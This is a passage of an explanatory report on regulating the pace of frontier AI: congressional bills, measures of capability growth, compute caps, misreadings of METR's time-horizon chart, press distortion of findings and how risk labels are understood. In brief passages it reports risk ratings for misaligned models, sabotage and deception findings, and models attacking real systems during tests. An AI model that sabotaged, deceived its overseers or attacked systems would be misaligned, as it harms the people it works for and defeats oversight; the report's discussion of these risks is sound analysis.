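In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because the delay may hurt Anthropic a good deal commercially and still do very little to postpone dangerous capabilities.

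### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Individual models |
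| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Individual models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Individual models and the pace |

A regulator who approves models one at a time can judge whether each is acceptable, but may have no power to act if every model passes and new ones arrive faster and faster. Approval at release also comes late if a company has already spent months using the model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act's power over growth would address both problems. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a capability that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time.

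None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would allow exceptions only for specific matters that the federal law already covers.

The proposals may do better in 2027. Legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, though they may still face resistance from the White House.

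### How a regulator would measure pace

The slope ratio is the obvious measure to use for a limit on capability growth, but METR's estimates of it for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company accused of growing too fast could choose an analysis that put it below the limit.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers use another measure to compare models, which is how well they predict text they have not seen (Pachocki, 2026). The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better, and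 unlike a benchmark score, the loss doesn't reach its limit as soon as models master a set of questions.

Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast. The two estimates cover different companies and periods, so they don't contradict each other. But under a law that capped growth at twice the old rate, one measure could be far over the limit and the other just under it.

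Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is why GPT-4o and o3 look alike on this measure. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

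A regulator can avoid most of these problems by limiting the inputs to AI progress. To enforce a waiting period, it needs only the date when a developer finished training a model and records of how staff used it afterwards. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, auditors check the figures, and a rule then cap the share for capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year.

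elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find the two kinds of rule about equally good, with a slight preference for caps. A cap slows research at once, whereas a waiting period does more in the long term, so they would ideally combine them. Input rules have their own weakness, which is that nobody can be sure how much any given limit slows progress. A regulator would still have to watch the capability trend to learn whether the rule was working.

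### Objections to limiting the pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies. That complaint was largely fair in mid-November, when he wrote it. Waiting periods and compute caps are now specific enough to argue about, but a general power to limit the growth of capabilities is still too vague.

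Others object that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main US advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. These replies are convincing for short delays. Amodei puts the US lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which leaves room for a delay of two to five months but not for one of several years. Lifland thinks many years are necessary but accepts that such a long delay would probably require an international agreement.

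A third objection is that limits on pace are crude, and that regulators should stop only the models that fail a safety assessment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Blocking deployment also doesn't prevent the theft of research methods. Since nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, he expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve dangerous ones. He prefers a six-month wait before companies can use new models in AI research, a cap on research computing, or both.

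The point about assessment is strong for misaligned systems, where there is no accepted test, but weaker for hazards such as cyberattacks, where a test led OpenAI to tighten its controls on Astra within days. Westover concedes that assessments should inform the pace, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do before assessment becomes reliable.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Every rule will sometimes trigger a response when there is no danger and sometimes fail to when there is. Which error matters more depends on the response. If a response has the same downside whether or not the danger is real, it is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds that downside divided by the harm the response would prevent. The numbers below are made up.

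| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra round of tests | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Filters on one kind of request | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Six-month slowdown | 20 | 50 | 40% |

A false alarm about a named hazard mostly hurts people in one field. Filters that block too much hinder legitimate biologists or security staff, but a developer can exempt vetted users and loosen the filters later. A missed alarm leaves the model without safeguards against that one hazard, and the gap is permanent if anyone can download the model.

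A false alarm about the trend does little harm if the response is another round of tests, but it does a lot of harm if the response is a general slowdown, which would delay all research, including medical research. Missing a real acceleration may be worse than missing any single hazard, because the acceleration shortens the lead time for every hazard that speeds up with it. Evaluators who keep to the old schedule will then miss warnings about specific hazards too.

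The table's last row shows why people who accept the same evidence disagree about a slowdown. If a slowdown prevented 500 units of harm instead of 50, it would be worth taking at a probability of only 4%. Westover thinks the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures already justify slowing down. Someone who expects less harm, or doubts that companies would use the time well, would want stronger evidence than METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

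The drawbacks of a precaution also depend on who gives up computing power for it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a company that takes extra computing power for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early lowers it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both figures are within one percentage point of those for the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. In this simulation, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research and very little from slowing down. This result assumes that more computing power speeds up safety research, which will be hard to accept for anyone who believes the research needs years however much computing power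 it gets.

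## Explaining a capability trend to non-specialists

Legislators and voters will have to judge proposals to slow AI down, and many of them will learn about the capability trend from a chart or a news story. The best-known chart is METR's, which plots models' time horizons against their release dates. It is a useful case because one of the people behind it has listed what readers get wrong about it.

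### How people misread METR's chart

Thomas Kwa was a main author on the 2025 paper that introduced the chart. In a January 2026 note published by METR, he wrote that he still believed the core results, but that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

| What people believe | Kwa's correction |
|---|---|
| The horizon is how long an AI can work alone | It is the amount of human work an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and the AI usually finishes much faster |
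| The figure is precise | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| It applies to all kinds of work | For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 2 minutes |
| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon | Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time |
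| Doubling the horizon doubles how much work AI can automate | The remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human work to fix |
| An AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project | METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so nobody can say what such a horizon would mean |

The belief about working alone is easy to form because "a five-hour horizon" sounds like a measure of stamina. The belief about handing over tasks probably matters more to an employer. Suppose someone has ten 4-hour tasks and a model with a 4-hour horizon, which completes about five of them. If checking each result takes an hour, the person spends 10 hours checking and 20 hours redoing the failures, so the model saves 10 of the original 40 hours.

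If the horizon doubled to 8 hours, the model would complete about 61% of the 4-hour tasks, assuming a typical success curve (a β of 2/3 in METR's formula). The person's share would fall only from 30 hours to about 25, and even that assumes the failures are no harder to fix than before, which Kwa doubts.

METR can't provide a figure for employers who need near-perfect reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. For most of 2026, METR had fewer than 300 tasks across all lengths.

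### How the caveats got lost

METR's chart does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR agreed that people misunderstood it, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". Two months later, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described how people were still reading the chart in different ways. Optimists took it as proof that AI would soon match skilled humans at most things, while some people worried about AI safety took it as proof of approaching catastrophe. Chief executives were changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

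Ordinary reporting also drops caveats. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly said that METR assesses software skills, but then said that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The length of the tasks doubles, but as the example above shows, a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as useful.

The same article explained an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth". This is a more serious error, because a horizon that doubles every seven months is growing at a constant percentage rate. A reader who thinks exponential growth already means a rising rate can't understand what was new in METR's November finding.

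The newsletter Understanding AI explains the unit better, describing the software tasks each model can complete by how long they would take a human programmer. This prevents readers from thinking the unit measures how long a model can keep working, though "can complete" leaves out that the model fails half the time.

The choice of headline figure also matters. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR also split its tasks into messier and cleaner halves, and that no model in that analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier tasks. It argues that this figure should have been the main result, and that the work would then have had much less impact. The 30% figure came from the same research as the rising line, but most people saw only the line. The newest models would surely do better on the messier tasks.

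### What the chart does support

Kwa defends his estimate that horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. Errors in single horizons hardly affect this rate because the horizons cover such a wide range. He gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose horizon could be half a second or 3 seconds. Over the 81 months between the releases of GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.5 months if it was 3 seconds, so a sixfold error in the starting point changes the result by about a month.

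This is a good defence of the average rate over many years. It is weaker support for claims that the rate has recently changed, because those depend on a few new models and on the longest tasks. Kwa cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who warns that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

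Forecasts are even less secure. Kwa reports that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how much harder or easier each further doubling gets, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050, even with the same past measurements.

Kwa's own example soon became outdated. The 2025 paper extended its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, and in January he thought the prediction had done well. By November, the best models could reportedly complete tasks about a working week long. About two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month well before 2030, in 7 months at the latest reported rate or 14 months at one doubling every seven months.

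### How people read growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate growth that multiplies by the same factor in every period. Someone who sees a time horizon rise from 2 hours to 4 in four months might expect it to keep gaining 2 hours every four months and reach 14 hours after two years. If it keeps doubling every four months instead, it will reach 128 hours.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups of researchers tested whether people understand growth differently when a chart's vertical scale is linear or logarithmic. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is therefore as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

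Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed people the number of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Those who saw the logarithmic chart understood less accurately how the pandemic had developed and made less accurate predictions. Their policy preferences and level of worry also differed, although everyone in the study had been hearing about COVID-19 for months.

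*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports the opposite result for predictions. At growth rates of around 31%, participants made better predictions on a logarithmic chart, where they only had to extend a straight line. Those predictions also didn't depend on the range of the vertical axis. The results may disagree because real deaths don't follow a steady exponential for long, so extending a straight line works better in a study of pure exponential growth than it did in the pandemic.

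The evidence on attitudes is also divided. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement. Chart scales can clearly affect what people understand, but whether they affect which policies people support is much less certain.

None of these experiments used an AI chart, but AI charts share some of the same geometry. On a linear chart 18 centimetres tall, with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the top, GPT-4's 4 minutes would be one millimetre above the bottom, and almost all earlier progress would look like a flat line. A field with much shorter time horizons, such as operating a computer through its screen, would also look flat. On a logarithmic chart, that field and programming would appear as two roughly parallel lines.

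A linear chart is especially bad at showing acceleration. In this made-up example, one horizon doubles every four months throughout, and the other starts doubling every two months after month 8.

| Month | Steady growth | Doublings so far | Faster after month 8 | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 2 |
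| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 16 hours | 4 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 64 hours | 6 |

On a chart marked in hours, steady doubling and accelerating growth both curve upwards, so a reader who saw only the steady line might well think progress was speeding up. A logarithmic chart in effect plots the number of doublings, so steady growth appears as a straight line and only real acceleration curves. Epoch's index behaves like a logarithmic chart even on an ordinary scale, because about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Choosing between the index and the time horizon therefore also means choosing a scale, which few readers would notice.

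A publisher could reasonably use a linear chart to show how long the tasks have become and a logarithmic one to show whether growth has sped up, with a sentence under each to explain what a straight line means. Both charts could also have small tick marks between the labelled values. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with Lithuanian participants, used these marks and describes them as especially important on the logarithmic scale.

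The newest and most interesting points on an AI chart are often the least certain, a problem that a chart of deaths mostly lacks. New experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary readers notice wide error bars, or know what a 50% success rate means for them.

### One finding in the headlines

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is an example of a carefully worded finding that changed as it spread. The estimate that the pace had roughly doubled applied only to well-specified tasks and had a range of 1.3 to 3. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

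| Source | Headline or summary | What is missing or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani, for the Associated Press | Developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" | The kind of task and the range |
| ABC News, same story | "twice as quickly as last year" | Also the word "around" |
| Scripps News, same story | "reportedly rapidly accelerating" | Any figure |
| EconoTimes | Benchmark progress "Accelerated 1.9-Fold" | The range |
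| Bot Mutiny | "About Twice as Fast", with most of the key evidence redacted | The kind of task and the range |

The Associated Press mentioned well-specified tasks, but only in the seventh paragraph. Its comparison with "a year ago" is also slightly wrong, because METR's slower baseline period ended in October 2025 and the faster growth had begun by November. A reader could easily conclude that the pace doubles every year, which METR did not find.

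ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) turned an approximate figure into an exact one by dropping one word. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) added "reportedly", which suggests that the acceleration might be a rumour. The uncertainty is actually about its size, which a range would convey better.

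EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) has the most accurate headline because it includes both the measure and the date of the change. The 1.9 figure looks more exact than it is, but the subheading includes caveats that the uncertainty is substantial and that there is no decisive evidence AI was the cause.

Specialists also drop qualifiers. In his list of conclusions, Mowshowitz gives the baseline and the range from 1.3 to 3, but he writes that "capabilities" are advancing at twice the old rate, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. He also calls the range a confidence interval, though METR offered it as a judgement.

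Lack of space is only part of the explanation. Lorica's two-minute article on the finding covers the kind of task, the range across different analyses, the lower figure with other developers' models, and the redactions in one short paragraph. That paragraph comes after the main result, so someone who reads only the headline won't see it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", so information was lost before any journalist saw the report.

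The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it reads like a measurement that fell below the threshold. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 40% and announces "no rain" has also given her best guess, but anyone planning an outdoor event would want to know about the 40%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The omission matters more because a doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The public wording put the company below that threshold, while the private wording left open whether it was. Three months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, which would have surprised people less if they had read the private version.

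Reporters could not restore the missing doubt. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accurately reported that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of its research. Axios quoted Anthropic admitting that it was less confident than in earlier reports.

Benzinga's paraphrase also reveals an easily missed difference between Anthropic's August figure and METR's November figure. The first compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the second compares the growth of model capabilities with their growth in an earlier period. A newspaper that reported "not yet twice" in August and "twice" in November would therefore misleadingly suggest a rise. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported concerns their own productivity. They reported it by reacting with emojis to informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

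### Rules for explaining a trend

An explanation of a capability trend should name the tasks and the baseline. "AI is twice as good" and "Anthropic is developing AI twice as quickly" both leave readers to guess what improved. "Well-specified tasks" is accurate but means little to most people. "Tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check" is longer but needs no explanation. The baseline needs dates, since "last year" turned out to be ambiguous. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues name the field, describing capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

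An explanation for the public should give a range, and METR's assessment contains three. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The figures from 1.1 to 2.9 come from other choices in the benchmark analysis, most of which, Brinsa reports, fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement, from 1.3 to 3, also accounts for its interviews and the evidence it couldn't publish. This last range is the best one for the public, provided that the writer presents it as a judgement. The confidence interval looks more scientific but would make the finding seem more certain than METR thinks it is.

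An explanation of a capability trend should say what the trend would change for the reader, because a growth rate means little to someone who has nothing to compare it with. A legislator can use the rate to decide how often companies should report, and an employer can use it to decide when to test a tool again. Trying to say what would change also exposes claims that the evidence can't support. For example, a writer who tries to say how many jobs will disappear will find nothing about jobs in METR's data.

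**A clear explanation separates the measured past from the forecast.** Mowshowitz's title combines them by describing AI research as "accelerating towards" possible self-improvement in 2027. In the article he calls the extrapolation naive and lists ways it could fail, but someone who sees only the title may think METR measured both. Using one sentence for what happened and another for what might happen is enough to prevent this.

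Writers should also tell readers when a company has withheld evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Few newspaper readers would want the table, but a writer can explain in one sentence why it exists.

These rules are based on known misreadings and on experiments about a different subject. They are sensible precautions, but nobody has shown that following them leaves readers better informed.

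### The same finding for two readers

A newspaper could report METR's November finding like this:

Anthropic's AI models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025 at tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, such as fixing a bug in a program. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that spent eleven weeks studying the company's records. METR says the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old pace. Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published report. If an AI tool failed at a clearly defined, checkable task six months ago, it may be worth trying again. The finding does not show that AI is improving as quickly at less clearly defined work, or predict how many jobs AI will replace.

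A legislator needs more about the consequences:

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR, which made the estimate, would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It thinks help from AI explains most of the speed-up, but it is unsure. The estimate covers one company, which removed most of the strongest evidence before publication. If the estimate is right, a developer that reports every six months now makes about as much progress between reports as it used to make in a year (eight months' worth at the low figure, eighteen at the high one). A law that takes eighteen months to come into force would do so after about three years' progress at the old pace. These figures describe the past year, and METR's view that nothing obvious prevents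 further acceleration in the next one is a forecast. Separate tests are needed to show which dangerous abilities the models have.

Both versions leave out the name of the index and the confidence interval because neither reader needs them to act. The legislator's version includes the cause because a speed-up caused by AI is more likely to continue than one caused by a single round of hiring.

A newspaper or parliamentary office could easily test either message before publishing it. It could show the message to a few dozen people and the Associated Press's opening sentence to a few dozen others, then ask both groups what kind of work had improved, whether the true figure could be 1.3, and whether METR had measured anything about 2027.

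## Explaining named hazards to non-specialists

Readers can see immediately from a named hazard what might go wrong, which they often can't tell from a capability trend. They can understand "AI could help someone make a biological weapon" without an explanation of units or growth rates. But the words "biological weapon" can also change how likely people think an attack is, regardless of the evidence.

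### Why a named danger seems likelier

Two psychologists, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their formula is:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here B is the alternative to A, and s (for "support") is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Listing specific ways A could happen raises s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent. This is called the unpacking effect.

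Suppose the phrase "a serious attack using AI" brings 2 units of support to mind, and "no such attack" brings 8. The judged probability of an attack is then 2/10, or 20%. The phrase "a serious attack using AI on a hospital, a power grid or anything else" describes the same event, but its support might be 3, which would raise the probability to 3/11, or 27%. If a writer instead listed the obstacles an attacker faces, and support for "no such attack" rose from 8 to 12, the original 20% would fall to 14%.

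Experts show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named three diagnoses from that last category, and they gave those three and the remaining possibilities 69% in total. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

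In a second experiment, 52 specialists each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%, though exactly one of the four had to happen. When medical students estimated only "survive this hospitalization" or "die during this hospitalization", the average estimates added up to 99%, so people don't simply exaggerate the probability of whatever a question asks about.

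Naming possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other diseases.

*Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known example involving terrorism. When asked what they would pay for life insurance on a single flight, people offered an average of about $14 for cover against death from terrorism and about $12 for cover against death from any cause. The second policy must be worth at least as much, because it includes the first. People would also pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for hospital insurance covering stays "for any reason". All the purchases were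 hypothetical.

Evidence from real insurance markets is less clear. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, report that before September 2001 American insurers covered terrorism for almost nothing as part of policies against all causes of loss, even though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had caused $725 million in insured damage. After the 2001 attacks, many excluded terrorism or charged high prices to cover it. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers and their customers had ignored dangers they thought too unlikely to worry about. But insurers had also just learned that one attack could lead to about $40 billion in claims, so the price change doesn't show the effect of naming the hazard alone.

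This research suggests that the public will tend to underrate a warning about overall capability compared with one about a named hazard, because the general warning does not specify the dangers. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A writer who compares "an AI-designed pandemic" with "other risks from AI" goes against this advice, because the first is much more specific than the second.

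### When detail makes a danger seem less likely

The unpacking effect depends on which examples are named. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when they named typical members of a category. When they named unusual ones, people judged the whole category less likely, which support theory in its original form can't explain. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* suggests that people may think about the named examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. A warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks that mentions only an obscure kind of attack could therefore make such attacks seem less likely overall.

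In a related effect, people's estimates depend partly on how a question divides up the possibilities, as though they started by giving each category an equal share. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the original experiments with 603 Americans and mostly replicated the results, though the effects were weaker.

Adding probabilities to a list can reverse the list's effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read about one kind of flea, some about seven, and some about seven with a probability for each. All participants marked how likely the infection seemed on a 0-to-100 scale that showed no numbers.

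| What people read after the 58% | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with a probability (adding up to 58%) | 48 |

In another experiment, participants thought a medicine that caused headaches in 70% of people was more likely to cause them than one that did so in 70.001%, because the description of the second gave its risk in two parts, 70% and 0.001%.

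Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, replicated the fall but traced much of it to a minority of readers. When asked to explain their ratings, 61% of those who had read the list with probabilities mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of those who had read about one flea. People who mentioned the total showed no effect, while those who didn't showed a large one. Some had averaged the seven small numbers instead of adding them.

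A writer who gives separate probabilities for several hazards should state the total next to them. Even a clear number may have little influence if the danger is frightening enough. When Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, the amount people would pay to remove it didn't change when the risk was ten times as large. This is a good reason to leave graphic descriptions out of a hazard message.

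### Labels that rate different things

Most people will meet a hazard finding as a label. AI companies use several that look alike but rate different things.

| Label | What it rates | What it is easy to mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 | The safeguards in place | How dangerous a model is |
| OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | What a model can do | How likely an attack is |
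| Anthropic's "very low" and "low" | The risk of catastrophe that remains after safeguards | How dangerous the model would be without them |

The same model could be rated "Critical" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's even if both companies agreed on the facts. "Critical" is especially easy to misread because in ordinary English it suggests an emergency that is already happening.

Anthropic's safety levels were confusing even to people who followed them. Until October 2024 a level could refer to a model or to its safeguards, and after that only to safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define each level's tests in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It has retired the levels for future models but still uses them to describe its current protections. A newspaper that mentions a level such as "ASL-3" has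 to explain all this, so it is better to describe the protections without using the term.

A risk label can also stay the same when the risk changes. Suppose "very low" means a chance below 1 in 1,000 and "low" means anything from there to 1 in 100. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would leave the label unchanged, while a much smaller rise from 9 to 11 in 10,000 would change it. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a misaligned Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so anyone who saw only the label "very low" would have missed the increase.

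A label doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

### From "very low" to "low" in the press

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios ran the headline "Anthropic sees AI risks rising", which is accurate but omits how high the risk is. The article does state early on that the risk of the most serious harms was still low.

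Other accounts changed the meaning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described misalignment as a category of "smaller hazards", but in Anthropic's policy the term means sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary written by AI, stated that Anthropic was withholding its unreleased Model 2 because of these risks. The statements about the risks and the model's unreleased status were both true, but the summary added the causal link between them. Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

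The focus on the misalignment label also drew attention away from a more concrete finding, a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that most coverage led with the misalignment rating, and describes the gap as the most serious thing in the report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, discovering the gap also led the company to revise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also became less sure of its rating for automated research, though the label stayed at "low". The change that got the headlines was therefore only one of three.

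A frightening hazard name can draw more attention than a reassuring risk rating. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". NDTV quoted that rating accurately in the text of its article, but the headline was *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

### What readers take "low" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried harder than most to fix the meaning of such words. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this by giving Americans sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability each one meant. People took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, even when they had the IPCC's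 definitions in front of them. A 2014 study by Budescu's group in 24 countries found much the same, and in both studies people understood the sentences better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

Those studies didn't cover judgments about AI, but the problem is probably worse for AI ratings. Anthropic's policy doesn't say what probability "low" or "very low" means. A weather forecaster might call a 10% chance of rain low, but a 10% chance of a global catastrophe would be enormous. A reader who takes Anthropic's label in its everyday sense could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more without knowing it.

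A company that cannot give a reliable number for a risk can still give a range, or compare the risk with its last report and say what changed. The public would learn more from "We think this risk is higher than in February, mainly because our models attacked real systems during tests" than from a change in rating from "very low" to "low".

### Coloured alerts and specific ones

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US Homeland Security Advisory System gave the public a general rating of the terrorism threat on five levels, from green ("low") to red ("severe"). The national rating never fell below yellow ("elevated"), so it was rarely informative. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that it communicated useful information to the public poorly and had lost credibility. When Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano announced its end in January 2011, she said it had given people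 little practical information.

Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, was meant to issue an alert only for a credible threat. Each alert would describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, list what people should do, and expire on a stated date.

The US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded terrorism warnings with alerts about specific threats, but then issued no alerts for more than four years because no threat met the new standard. In December 2015 it added bulletins to describe general trends in terrorism rather than specific threats. Officials had found that they needed a way to warn that danger was growing before they knew where it would appear. The colour-coded warnings failed mainly because they lacked explanation and advice, which a warning about an AI capability trend can include.

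The comparison with AI fails in other ways:

- A terrorist plot has a time and a place, so an alert about it can expire. A model that can break into networks keeps that ability, and the warning should stand until better defences or a new test changes the picture.
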